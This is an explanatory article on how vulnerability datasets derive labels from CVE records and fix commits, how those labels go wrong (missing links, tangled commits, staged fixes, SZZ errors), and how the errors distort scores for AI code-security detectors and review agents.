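# Label noise in vulnerability datasets built from public CVE reports, and its effect on the measured accuracy of AI code-security auditors

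## How does a public CVE report become a label on a piece of code?

A vulnerability dataset is a collection of pieces of source code, usually single functions, each labeled vulnerable or safe. Researchers use these datasets both to train AI systems to find security flaws and to score them. Most dataset builders use a program to derive the labels from public reports of known vulnerabilities and the code changes that fixed them, instead of labeling each function by hand. Many of the resulting labels are wrong, a problem called label noise. The meaning of a published accuracy figure therefore depends on how the labels were inferred from those reports.

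A CVE record gives a known software vulnerability a number and a short description under a public scheme called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, takes in these records and adds detail. *CVEfixes* (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2021) lists what an NVD entry holds: a publication date, the description, links to references, the affected products, a severity score and a weakness type. The weakness type comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogue, in which CWE-787, for example, means an out-of-bounds write. If the flaw was in open-source software and the developers have fixed it, the entry should also gain a link to the fix. Not every record will get these details promptly. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) notes that NIST announced in April 2026 that it would enrich the riskiest records first,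 after CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

The link to the repair usually leads to a commit. Open-source developers keep a program's history in a repository, and a commit is one saved change in that history. Each commit has a hash (an identifying string of letters and digits), a message from its author, and a pointer to its parent, the version before it. A diff is a line-by-line comparison of two versions, with deleted and added lines marked. Anyone with the hash of a fix commit, the commit that repaired a vulnerability, can rebuild every file as it stood just before and just after the repair.

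### One record, four labels

CVE-2019-11922 concerns Zstandard, a compression library from Facebook. NVD's *CVE-2019-11922 Detail* describes a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of operations, in the library's one-pass compression functions before version 1.3.8. An attacker could use it to write bytes past the end of an output buffer if that buffer was smaller than the recommended size. Most of the references in Alpine Linux's *CVE-2019-11922*, a mirror of the record, are notices from software vendors. One has the tag "Patch", which a dataset builder's program looks for, and links to commit 3e5cdf1 in the zstd repository on GitHub.

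The program downloads the repository, compares the commit with its parent and picks out every function whose text differs. In this commit, four functions differ. BigVul, one of the most popular datasets, contains the old version of all four, each labeled "vulnerable". Zhang and Chen looked at the diff and found that only one of the four edits changes what the library does when it runs. The other three add debugging messages.

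Under the standard labelling rule, as *DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) states it for its own dataset, if the fix commit changed a function, the version before the commit is labelled vulnerable and the version after it safe, and every unchanged function in the same files is labelled safe. An unofficial copy of BigVul, described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "bigvul"*, stores such data in fields for the function before the commit, the function after it, the commit message, the project and the language, plus a small integer named "vul".

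No one confirms at this point that the linked commit is the real repair, that each changed function contained the flaw, or that the rest of the file is clean. Datasets also copy the weakness type automatically. For the Zstandard flaw, the NVD assigned CWE-362, a race condition, but the CVE programme's own record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-11922*, has CWE-787, the out-of-bounds write. Such disagreement is common enough to matter for any test that asks a model to name the type of flaw. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) compared the NVD's types for 15,556 open-source CVEs with types derived from the code and found that 49.70% matched exactly.

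### What survives each step

In *Beyond the Diff*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) applied a version of this procedure to the whole NVD and published the counts. They update the resulting dataset, VulSpot, every month.

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| CVE records downloaded | 404,454 |
| CVEs with a patch-tagged link to a usable commit | 30,773 |
| Function versions extracted from those commits | 1,251,421 |
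| Function versions kept after filtering and removal of exact duplicates | 503,332 |

The largest loss comes at the first step, because only about one CVE in thirteen has a link tagged as a patch that leads to a commit on GitHub or the Linux kernel's own server. Flaws in closed-source products have no public commit to link to, and open-source flaws are also left out if their records lack the link. A model's score on such a dataset therefore covers only the minority of known vulnerabilities whose records include such a link.

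Ouchebara and Dupont then discard merge commits (which join two lines of development), commits that touch more than 300 files, and files larger than two megabytes. The NVD often lists separate commits for the same Linux fix, one for the main version of the kernel and one for each older version that received it, so they keep only the commit to the main version. They drop any CVE that still points to more than one commit. A parser splits the remaining files into functions and pairs the old and new versions by name, signature and order. They label functions that the fix deleted entirely as vulnerable and functions that it added as safe.

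Of the 503,332 rows that remain, 28,334 (5.6%) are labeled "vulnerable". They come from 24,257 CVEs and 3,634 repositories in 21 programming languages. Ouchebara and Dupont use stricter criteria than the standard recipe for labeling changed functions vulnerable. About 92% of the safe rows are functions that the fix never touched, up to twenty from each file, and only about 6% are repaired versions of vulnerable ones. So "safe" mostly means that no fix commit in the collection changed the function. Ouchebara and Dupont acknowledge that these functions are only assumed safe and may contain unknown flaws.

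A dataset's contents also depend on where its CVE records come from. The Linux kernel project gained the right to issue its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and has assigned thousands a year since. In VulSpot's C and C++ portion, 75.1% of the vulnerable functions come from the kernel. A dataset collected in 2020 has a quite different mix of projects, even if its builders followed the same rule.

### The datasets that recur

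Five datasets carry most of the evidence on label noise, and they do not all begin with a CVE.

The oldest of these datasets is Devign. To build it, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) searched four large C projects for commits whose messages matched security keywords such as "DoS" and "injection". Four security researchers then spent about 600 hours sorting the 48,687 matching commits by hand into 23,355 that fixed a vulnerability and 25,332 that did not. They used no CVE records. Each changed function received the same label as its commit, so a "safe" function in Devign is one changed by a commit that the researchers judged not to be a security fix. As a result, almost half of the dataset is labelled "vulnerable", a far higher proportion than in real software. Zhou and colleagues released the data for two of the projects, the video library FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. Many later papers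 call this data CodeXGLUE, after a benchmark collection that includes it.

Fan, Li and colleagues built BigVul from CVEs. As they describe in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (2020), they crawled the CVE database, followed its links to GitHub and extracted the code changes for 3,754 vulnerabilities in 348 projects. CVEfixes does the same for the whole NVD and for many languages. Its first release, in 2021, covered 5,365 CVEs, 5,495 fix commits and 50,322 changed functions or methods in 27 languages. A single careless commit can strongly affect these totals. The web-publishing system GeniXCMS supplies 14,235 of the changed methods, or 28% of the total, although it is not among the ten projects with the most CVEs or the ten with the most fix commits.

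For DiverseVul, Chen and colleagues used two websites that track security issues, snyk.io and Red Hat's Bugzilla, and consulted the NVD only to look up weakness types. Discussions on such sites mention both the commit that introduced a flaw and the one that fixed it. To exclude introducing commits, they skipped links in comments containing "introduced" or "first included" and manually checked every commit that changed ten or more functions. The dataset was built from 7,514 commits in 797 projects.

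Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, built PrimeVul by merging BigVul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and a similar dataset called CrossVul, removing duplicates and applying stricter labelling rules. They left out Devign because they had found that many of its commits were unrelated to security.

| Dataset | Year | Language | Functions labelled vulnerable | Share of dataset | How the builders found fix commits |
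|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 2019 | C | 11,888 | nearly half | Keywords in commit messages, then hand sorting |
| BigVul | 2020 | C/C++ | 11,823 | 4.5% | Links in CVE records |
| CVEfixes | 2021 | 27 languages | 8,932 (C/C++ part) | about 5% | Links in NVD records |
| DiverseVul | 2023 | C/C++ | 18,945 | 5.4% | Links on two security issue trackers |
| PrimeVul | 2024 | C/C++ | 6,968 | 3% | Merged from earlier datasets |

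The counts in the first three rows come from Chen and colleagues, who used a later release of CVEfixes that runs to August 2022. Other papers report somewhat different totals for the same dataset. Zhang and Chen, for instance, count 10,900 vulnerable functions in BigVul.

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading software engineering and security venues from 2020 to 2024. BigVul and Devign were each used in 36 of them. ReVeal, a smaller dataset built from the security trackers of the Chromium browser and the Debian operating system, was used in 22. At least one of the three appears in 53 of the 81 papers, so an error in one dataset can affect a large share of the published results.

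The alternatives are slow, produce small datasets, or use code unlike real code. Risse and colleagues had two security researchers independently check 300 functions, which took more than 150 hours. At half an hour per function, checking just the vulnerable functions in DiverseVul would take about 9,500 hours. SVEN, which its builders labelled by hand, has 1,606 functions and covers nine weakness types. Running the code to see whether the flaw occurs takes even longer. Zhang and Chen cite Google's guidance that just writing the small program that feeds test inputs to a piece of code usually takes several hours and requires knowledge of the project.

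Artificial test programs come with reliable labels, but their flaws follow known patterns and lack the complexity of real projects. Companies are reluctant to publish their own vulnerable code. Croft, Xie and Babar (2021), in *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction*, reviewed 61 papers and reported that many in the field regard data as the main barrier to industrial use of vulnerability prediction models. Fix commits therefore seem an attractive source of labels, because a developer who knew the program has already located the flaw and the record is freely available.

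### How a score comes out of the labels

Suppose a test set has 1,000 functions, of which 50 have the label "vulnerable". That is close to the proportion in BigVul. A model reads each function and either flags it or clears it, with these (invented) results:

| | Labelled vulnerable | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Model clears it | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

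Recall is the share of labelled flaws that the model finds, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of its warnings that match a labelled flaw, here 30 of 60, or 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 55% here. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. The false positive rate is the share of functions labelled safe that the model flags anyway, here 30 of 950, or 3.2%.

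Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that agree with the labels, is 95% in this example. A model that never flagged anything would also get 95%, which is why papers on imbalanced datasets prefer F1. Ding and colleagues object to F1 too, arguing that it doesn't show how many false alarms a developer would have to read. They propose capping the false positive rate at 0.5% and reporting the share of vulnerable functions that the model misses under that cap.

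Real results can closely resemble the invented ones. The best of the eleven model designs that Chen and colleagues tested had a recall of 43.3%, a precision of 51.8%, an F1 of 47.2% and a false positive rate of 3.5%. At that false positive rate, a project with 10,000 safe functions would get about 350 false alarms.

Every cell of the table depends on the stored label. If a function labelled vulnerable is harmless, a model that correctly calls it safe is counted as missing a vulnerability, which lowers its recall. When a model finds an unreported flaw in a function labelled safe, the finding counts as a false positive.

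### What the different auditors read

AI code-security auditors see different amounts of the program, so how closely the label matches the question they are asked also varies.

A detector is a model trained on labelled functions to classify new ones, one at a time, as vulnerable or safe. The five detectors in Zhang and Chen's experiments illustrate the range of designs. LineVul and CodeT5 split the function's text into tokens. Devign and ReVeal turn the function into a graph that represents its syntax, the order in which statements can run and the movement of data between variables. DeepDFA uses a graph of the possible order of execution and attaches facts about data flow to it. Devign and ReVeal are also the names of datasets introduced in the same papers as the detectors. Detectors are the main subject of the literature, and 88% of the papers in Risse and colleagues' survey define the task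 as a yes-or-no question about a single function.

A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives the function in a written request and answers without training on the dataset. Ding and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, once with two worked examples in the prompt and once with an instruction to reason step by step. These models have far more general knowledge than a small detector, but in such tests they still receive only the function.

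A function alone often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. One function in DiverseVul, from Google's TensorFlow project, divides by a number that its caller supplies, and it crashes if the number is zero. This is a vulnerability only if some caller can pass a zero, and the callers are elsewhere in the program. Risse and colleagues examined 151 functions from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul that they had confirmed to be vulnerable, and they could not have decided any of the cases from the function alone. A model that labels such a function correctly has either guessed or relied on something other than the flaw.

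A review agent is a language model with tools. It reads a code change or a whole repository, opens other files, searches for callers, may run the program, and then writes up its security findings. Zhang and Chen used an agent with these abilities, Claude Opus 5.0 running in the programming tool Claude Code, to check dataset labels rather than to review code. In the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, autonomous systems searched projects totalling 54 million lines of code and found 54 synthetic vulnerabilities.

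A review agent outputs a list of findings rather than a yes or no for each function, so the tester has to match findings to known vulnerabilities before scoring it. The tester usually picks one known vulnerability as the target and decides whether any finding describes it. Recall is the share of targets found. Precision depends on how the tester treats the other findings. A false positive rate has no obvious denominator, because the agent gives no verdict on code it doesn't mention.

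## How does a dataset come to treat the wrong commit as the fix?

The standard labelling rule marks every function changed in a fix commit as "vulnerable", so if a dataset builder's program mistakes an ordinary commit for the fix, it can produce many wrong labels. If the program misses the real fix, the flawed function either stays out of the dataset or, when another fix changed the same file, enters it as "safe".

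### Missing, dead and misleading links

In *Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted the 235,341 records in the NVD on 28 March 2024 into four groups, based on whether a record links to a Git hosting site such as GitHub and whether the NVD had tagged a link "Patch". Three research engineers then took a random sample of 339 to 384 records from each group and searched separately for a commit that fixed each vulnerability, spending up to 20 minutes per record. The team also wrote a program that collects commits from the links, and checked samples of its output by hand.

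| Links in the record | Records | Sampled records for which an engineer found a fix | Program's commits that were real fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git link with "Patch" tag | 15,732 | 98.4% | 97.3% |
| Git link, no tag on it | 2,813 | 86.7–89.1% | 83.9% |
| No Git link, "Patch" tag on another page | 51,958 | 14.4–17.0% | 80.9% |
| No Git link, no tag | 164,838 | 8.3–9.9% | 84.1% |

The last column makes the bottom two rows look better than they are, because the program found a candidate commit for only 1,815 of their 216,796 records. Many of the 216,796 concern closed-source products.

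The "Patch" tag is an unreliable guide to the fix. On more than 50,000 records it marks a page outside any Git site, and the engineers could get from that page to a fix only about one time in six or seven. Most untagged Git links did lead to a real fix, and the rest usually went to an issue, a release page or the project's home page. If a link goes to an issue or a pull request (a proposed change that may contain many commits), the program takes every commit it finds there. Even tagged links can stop working, because a project can delete, rename or hide its repository, or rewrite its history so that the old hash no longer exists.

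Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues put the program's overall accuracy at 87.0%, but that figure pools four samples of similar size. Most of the commits came from the first group, and weighting each group by the number of commits it supplied gives about 94%. The team estimates that all its hand checks took 105 person-hours for 3,627 commits, or under two minutes each. In that time a reviewer can see that a commit changes the right component in a plausible way, but can hardly establish that it removes the flaw.

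Security trackers are no more accurate at identifying fixes. Of the commits the team sampled from Snyk, one of DiverseVul's two sources, 87.7% were real fixes, compared with 92.5% of those from GitHub's Advisory Database.

Closed-source software explains only part of the missing links. In *Automated Mapping of Vulnerability Advisories onto their Fix Commits* (2021), Hommersom, Sabetta and colleagues studied 1,248 open-source vulnerabilities whose fix commits had already been identified manually. They searched each vulnerability's NVD references for the first eight characters of a known fix commit's hash and found a match for only 11.46%. Searching commit messages for the CVE number found a fix for 12.18%, and the two methods together found fixes for 22.36%.

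*Can Highlighting Help GitHub Maintainers Track Security Fixes?* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later examined 2,000 CVEs in Java packages, all with a patch link in GitHub's Advisory Database. The NVD page had a commit link for 30% of them. This is higher than the earlier count but still low, and the share was below 10% in most years before 2020. One example is CVE-2013-1814, a leak of account details in Apache Rave. The developers fixed it in March 2013 and GitHub's database identified the fix in 2023, but the NVD still had no link to it in November 2024. Datasets built from NVD links therefore over-represent recent vulnerabilities.

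Liu and colleagues also had to clean their links, keeping 3,573 of the 7,242 CVEs for which they had commits. They removed unreachable repositories, commits outside the project's main history, hashes that did not match the actual patch, and very large projects such as Linux. They took the first commit when the NVD or GitHub listed several for a CVE, which is simple but arbitrary.

### What commit messages leave out

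Dataset builders who don't trust the links can search commit messages instead. According to *Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026), early tools searched for words as general as "fix" and "bug". Those words also match ordinary repairs. Security terms are more selective but still match many commits that don't fix vulnerabilities. Devign's builders discarded more than half of their keyword matches after sorting them by hand.

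Keyword searches also miss real fixes. Developers often keep a commit message vague on purpose, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before users have updated. Researchers call this a silent fix. *PATCHSEEKER* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which one open-source project in four fixed security bugs this way. Its example is CVE-2023-27898, a flaw in the automation server Jenkins that let an attacker's script run in an administrator's browser. The fix's whole commit message is "[SECURITY-3037]". The code reveals more, because it adds steps that clean up text before Jenkins displays it, but a keyword search covers only the message.

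Silent fixes can also end up among the examples of harmless commits. In *COMMITSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) chose 1,118 commits as non-fixes for testing their tool, CommitShield, because the commit messages contained no typical fix keywords. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged that none was a vulnerability fix. That suggests the error is rare in their data, although a person checking a silent fix sees the same uninformative message and could miss it too.

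Language models have the same difficulty. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the CVE details, commit message and code change for 100 true fixes and 100 false ones. It accepted 11 false fixes and rejected 28 true ones. Some of the rejected fixes were silent, and for others the decisive evidence was in a bug report or discussion that the model was not given.

### Repairs in several stages, and copies of one repair

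Most labelling programs assume that one commit repairs one vulnerability, but CVE-2018-8825, a buffer overflow in Google's TensorFlow, took more than one to repair. Dong, Susilo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Commit*, found no patch listed in the public vulnerability databases, so they reconstructed the repair from the project's history. On 20 March 2018 the developers made TensorFlow check that a model file has a valid structure. A file could pass that check and still contain impossible values, such as a dimension of zero, so on 5 April, after 586 other commits, they added a second set of checks in a different source file.

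A dataset that included only the March commit would label the code after that commit "safe", although an attacker could still trigger the flaw. It would also omit the function that the April commit repaired.

To see how often this happens, Dong and colleagues collected 2,374 CVEs with public fix commits from 30 popular projects in C/C++, Java and Python. For 562 (24%), the sources listed more than one commit. That count includes backports, which are copies of a fix that developers apply to older versions they still support. A backport repairs nothing new in the main version, but a program that counts commits can't easily distinguish it from a second stage of the repair.

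Two researchers then inspected all 562 cases recorded with several commits and a random 1,200 of those recorded with one. They removed backports and searched the 33 days on either side of each known fix for commits that the databases had missed. Their final set has 1,207 vulnerabilities, of which 188 (16%) needed several commits, three on average. Because they inspected every recorded multi-commit case but only a sample of the others, the 16% doesn't estimate how common such repairs are. The share also depends on how fixes are counted, since Dong and colleagues count the same edit applied in several places as one fix, whereas the NVD and GitHub's database may count it as several.

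Backports cause a different problem from missed stages. They put the same flaw in the dataset several times in almost the same code, though the labels on the copies may well be right. If some copies go into the training data and others into the test data, a detector can score well by recognising a function it has already seen. VulSpot's filters remove such copies for Linux, but its rule of dropping every CVE that still has several commits also removes genuine repairs made in stages. The rule also can't detect a staged repair when the NVD lists only its first part.

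### Letting a tool find the fix

If the record has no link, a tool can rank the project's commits by how likely each is to be the fix. PatchFinder first compares the CVE description with every commit, using shared words and a small language model trained on code, and keeps the 100 closest. A second model, trained on known pairs of CVEs and fixes, then reorders those 100. The later version of Prospector relies mainly on hand-written rules and gives most weight to a commit that names the CVE or that an advisory mentions.

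PatchSeeker tries to compensate for poor commit messages. When a message is too short, one model writes a description of the code change and adds it to the original. Another model converts the CVE description and each message into lists of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for a vulnerability and its fix, so the tool returns the commits whose lists are closest to the CVE's.

The usual measure is recall in the top ten, roughly the share of true fixes that appear among a tool's first ten suggestions. Recall varies widely with the test.

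| Tool | In its developers' own test | In later tests by other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Prospector | 84.0% | 88.2%; about 68% |
| PatchFinder | 80.6% | 55.7%; 48% |
| PatchSeeker | 87.1% | – |

The 88.2% and 55.7% come from Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, who used CVEs published between March and September 2024. Each CVE had a tagged commit link, which helps Prospector because advisory mentions are one of the signals it uses. The 68% is derived from the margin by which PatchSeeker beat Prospector on 5,000 CVEs. The commits counted as correct in that test come from the MoreFixes dataset, whose builders had used Prospector to find commits, so the test partly measures PatchSeeker against Prospector's output.

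Recall in the top ten also overstates how well a tool can label a dataset, because each label needs the correct commit, not a list that contains it. PatchFinder ranked the correct commit first for only 22% of the 2024 fixes. Its filter can also discard the correct commit before it reaches the second model. Nguyen, Li and colleagues found that this happened for 1,989 of their 5,000 CVEs. For one flaw in the network tool tcpdump, the filter discarded the correct commit even though its message contained the CVE number and the phrase "buffer over-read", which also appears in the CVE description.

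Favia, a system by Storhaug and colleagues, adds a language-model agent after the ranking. The agent examines each of PatchFinder's ten candidates in a copy of the repository as it stood just before that commit. It can look up the CVE and its weakness type, search the code and open files, and it gives a verdict with reasons after at most 20 steps. Across three open-weight models, the agent accepted 94–98% of the true fixes among the candidates, but only 23–39% of the commits it accepted were the recorded fix. When the researchers swapped in randomly chosen commits, as many earlier papers had done, that share rose to 59–82%, because most random commits have nothing to do with security and are easy to reject.

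The agent also can't recover a fix that PatchFinder left out of the ten candidates. Storhaug and colleagues report in one place that 48% of fixes reached the agent and in another that 1,081 of 1,857 (58%) did, so the whole system finds roughly half. Its precision may be somewhat higher than measured, since a real follow-up fix missing from the dataset would count as an error.

An automatic matching tool picks the commit that most resembles the CVE description, so its wrong answers tend to look right. CVE-2014-9625 is a flaw in the VLC media player's updater, where shortening a 64-bit number to 32 bits can leave a buffer too small. PatchFinder's sixth suggestion for the fix was a commit that adds a missing error check to a text-encoding function. CommitShield and another language-model tool both accepted it, on the grounds that an unchecked error could have security consequences. Favia's agent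 rejected it because the file, the function and the type of flaw were all different.

Dataset builders would need Prospector for records without a tagged commit link, so its precision on those records may be the most relevant figure for them. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of its suggestions for such records and confirmed 73.0%. Adding the suggested commits to a dataset would extend its coverage, but more than a quarter of them would be wrong. Fixes made in stages are even harder to identify. HARPOON, a tool Dong and colleagues designed for such fixes, recovered the complete set of commits for 104 of the 188 cases.

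### Tracing the flaw back to its origin

Some datasets also need the introducing commit, for instance to test whether a review agent would have caught the flaw when a developer first proposed the code. CVE records rarely help here, so most researchers use a method called SZZ, after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It works backwards from the fix:

1. List the lines that the fix commit deleted or modified.
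2. For each line, ask the version-control system which earlier commit last changed it. Git's command for this is called "blame".
3. Report those earlier commits as the ones that introduced the flaw.

SZZ assumes that the lines a developer removed are the lines that were wrong, so it has nothing to trace when a fix only adds lines. Wu and colleagues give an example from networking code, in a program that dropped a packet carrying a request to close a connection but still acted on the request, closing the connection too early. The developers fixed this by adding lines that clear the request, and none of the older SZZ variants found the commit that introduced the bug. CommitShield found it by comparing the added code with the file's history, where an earlier commit had included the same step for other packets but not for this one.

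Most fixes delete something, because a diff shows an edited line as a deletion followed by an addition. But the deleted line may not have caused the vulnerability. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes a heap overflow in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing service. The developers added a condition to an existing "if" statement, so the diff shows the old statement as deleted. SZZ then identifies the commit that added the old statement as the source of the vulnerability, although the dangerous statement is elsewhere.

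The last commit to touch a line may also have changed only its layout. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) describes later variants of SZZ that try to correct for this. AG-SZZ ignores comments and formatting, and RA-SZZ ignores edits that reorganise code without changing its behaviour. A-SZZ was the first to use added lines. V-SZZ, designed for vulnerabilities, follows a line back to its earliest version.

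Wu and colleagues compared six SZZ variants on 284 C/C++ vulnerabilities. Precision ranged from 43% to 55% and recall from 47% to 79%, so for most variants about half of the commits they identified as introducing a vulnerability were wrong. V-SZZ had the best recall. CommitShield reached 74% precision and 82% recall, but when it finds no introducing commit, it selects the most recent earlier commit to the file. The dataset also lists only one introducing commit per vulnerability, so a tool that correctly finds a second one gets a lower precision score.

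*Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) criticises earlier evaluations of SZZ for using few projects and limited or unverified data. A newer tool, *MAS-SZZ* (2026), uses several language-model agents to work out the cause of the flaw from the CVE description before tracing any lines, and its F1 was up to 65% higher than the best SZZ algorithm's. Like the other tools, it assumes that the fix commit it is given is correct. If 90% of a dataset's fix commits are right, and a tool finds the introducing commit 79% of the time when it starts from the right fix, then only about 71% of the vulnerabilities are traced to the correct introducing commit.

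### Fewer tags from 2026

The supply of tagged links is now likely to shrink. On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would stop trying to add details to every CVE record. It had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same months of 2025. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* lists what it will still enrich: vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in "critical software" as a presidential order defines it, which includes programs that run with special privileges. Other new records go into a lowest-priority class. NIST also moved its backlog, which had been growing since early 2024, to "Not Scheduled".

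The links come with the CVE record, so this change should not affect them. But NIST's staff add the reference tags and the weakness type during enrichment, and they also search the web for material the record lacks. A record outside the three priority groups may never get any of this. A pipeline that requires NIST's "Patch" tag, as VulSpot's does, would skip the vulnerability even if the record links straight to the fix. The dataset would lean further towards software that matters to the US government.

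A builder could instead accept untagged Git links as well as tagged ones. In the 2024 records, this would have lowered the share of correct commits only from 97.3% to about 95%, because the untagged group was small. That group will now grow, but its accuracy, which was 83.9% in the 2024 sample, will probably rise too, because it will include many good links that NIST's staff would once have tagged. A fix link that someone adds months after publication may stay untagged, because NIST no longer re-examines every enriched record that someone modifies. It now does so only if it knows that the change materially affects the details it added.

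## Why are many functions changed by a fix not vulnerable?

Even when the fix commit is correctly identified, the standard labelling rule mislabels any function that the commit changes but that did not contain the flaw. This happens often because developers edit other code in the same commit as the repair, out of necessity or for convenience.

### Edits unrelated to the flaw

Researchers call a commit that mixes a fix with other work a tangled commit. One example, from the Java web framework Spring, has a title that begins "Polishing and minor refactoring". In *Code Change Intention, Development Artifact and History Vulnerability*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) counted 164 changed lines in this commit, two of which concern the vulnerability. The other changes reorganise code and adjust features, and include renaming a class and one of its variables. A rename changes every line that uses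 the old name, so every function with such a line gets the label "vulnerable".

Much smaller edits have the same effect. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, give an example from FFmpeg in which the changed line only replaces a constant with a named macro of equal value. Chen and colleagues checked 50 functions labeled vulnerable from DiverseVul and 50 from BigVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul combined. The commit changed only whitespace in two of the DiverseVul functions and three of the others.

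A program can catch whitespace edits by ignoring spaces and line breaks when it compares versions, as VulSpot's does. VulSpot also never labels a function in a test file vulnerable, because developers often change tests along with the repair. It is much harder for a program to recognise that a reorganised function still behaves as before.

### Edits that the repair requires elsewhere

Other functions must change for the repair to work. Risse and colleagues give the example of a buffer overflow that a developer stops by adding a parameter for the buffer's size. Every function that calls the repaired one must then change to pass that size, although only the repaired function wrote past the buffer. Developers also change harmless code to avoid confusion. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi describe a Chromium flaw in code that set an option called "read_only" to true instead of passing a protected memory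 object. When fixing it, the developers also replaced harmless "false" values with null pointers.

Such edits are harder to filter out than whitespace changes or renames, because they change the program's logic and relate to the vulnerability. The table shows how often two teams of reviewers traced a wrong label to each kind of edit. It omits labels that were wrong because the commit wasn't a fix. The counts for Croft, Babar and Kholoosi are calculated from their published percentages.

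| Dataset | Reviewers | Unrelated edit | Edit that supports the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | Croft, Babar and Kholoosi | 8 | 9 |
| BigVul | Risse and colleagues | 19 | 29 |
| Devign | Croft, Babar and Kholoosi | 6 | 3 |
| Devign | Risse and colleagues | 4 | 19 |
| DiverseVul | Risse and colleagues | 11 | 23 |

In Risse and colleagues' samples, supporting edits caused about two thirds of these errors (71 of 105). Croft, Babar and Kholoosi found slightly more unrelated edits than supporting ones (14 against 12). Part of the difference probably comes from the Croft team's more lenient definition of a vulnerable function, which can include one that calls vulnerable code. The two teams' category names are also confusing, so the table follows their definitions. Risse and colleagues equate their "structural changes" with the other team's "irrelevant code changes", but by its definition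 that category covers style edits and refactoring.

### Flaws in several functions, and functions cut short

Some flaws span more than one function. For example, one function may compute a wrong length and another may use it to copy data. Chen and colleagues found that five of the 50 DiverseVul functions they checked, and six of the 50 from the older datasets, held only part of a flaw. They counted all eleven labels as wrong. Ding and colleagues later used the same category in their audit.

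A developer may also repair a different function from the one where the damage occurs. Risse and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues that found this in about a quarter of the vulnerabilities examined. Datasets built from fixes label the repaired function, so they would often disagree with a dataset built from crash reports. In one BigVul entry, the labelled function is "ipow", but when Zhang and Chen tested it, they found the fault in "print_object".

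Extraction can also make a label wrong by dropping part of a function. BigVul's entry 177956 contains only 23 lines of a function that is 129 lines long in the original project. The invalid memory access is in the missing part, and the 23 lines compile and run without any fault. The vulnerable label therefore fits the full function but not the stored text. A model that correctly calls the stored text safe is marked wrong, which lowers its score.

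### The four functions in the zstd fix

Zhang and Chen used a language-model agent to check BigVul's four "vulnerable" labels for the Zstandard flaw, CVE-2019-11922. The agent ran the versions of the library from before and after the fix.

When Zstandard compresses data, it uses the function ZSTD_buildCTable to write several small tables to the output. Some tables need only one byte, and before the fix, the function wrote that byte without checking whether the output buffer had room. The library checked for space only before writing the first table, so in an undersized buffer one table could use up the remaining space and leave none for the next.

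The agent needed three attempts to trigger the flaw. It used AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. In the first attempt, the test program made the bad write, so the result proved nothing about the library. The agent then tried many buffer sizes, at compression levels 1 to 19 and with 40 kinds of input, to find a size that made one table end on the buffer's last byte. Finally, it chose an input of 40 records that made the library use the one-byte form for the next table.

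AddressSanitizer detected a one-byte write just past the end of a 192-byte buffer in the old version. The same input produced an ordinary error about the buffer being too small in the fixed version. Without AddressSanitizer, the old version would have shown no sign of trouble, because the stray byte overwrites whatever comes next in memory.

| Function | What the fix changed | What happened in the test | Verdict |
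|---|---|---|---|
| ZSTD_buildCTable | Added a check for remaining space | Made the bad write; adding the check here removed it | Vulnerable |
| ZSTD_compressSequences_internal | Added a debug message | Called ZSTD_buildCTable; ran 12 times on each version, reaching the disputed line three times, with no fault of its own | Safe |
| ZSTD_encodeSequences | Added a debug message | Played no part in the bad write; ran three times on each version, including the disputed lines, with no fault | Safe |
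| ZSTD_encodeSequences_body | Added a debug message | Same as ZSTD_encodeSequences | Safe |

The NVD's weakness type, a race condition, is wrong as well, because this overflow happens every time a program uses the same input and buffer size. The mistake seems to have started with Facebook, which wrote the CVE record. In MITRE's copy, Facebook called the flaw a race condition in the description but entered the correct weakness type. A model that answered "out-of-bounds write" would be correct but would be marked wrong if scored against the NVD's label.

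### Finding the flaw when the fix only adds code

Missing checks like the one in Zstandard also cause a problem for datasets that mark the vulnerable lines as well as the function. Most of these datasets mark the lines that the fix deleted or modified, so they have nothing to mark in the old version if the fix only adds lines.

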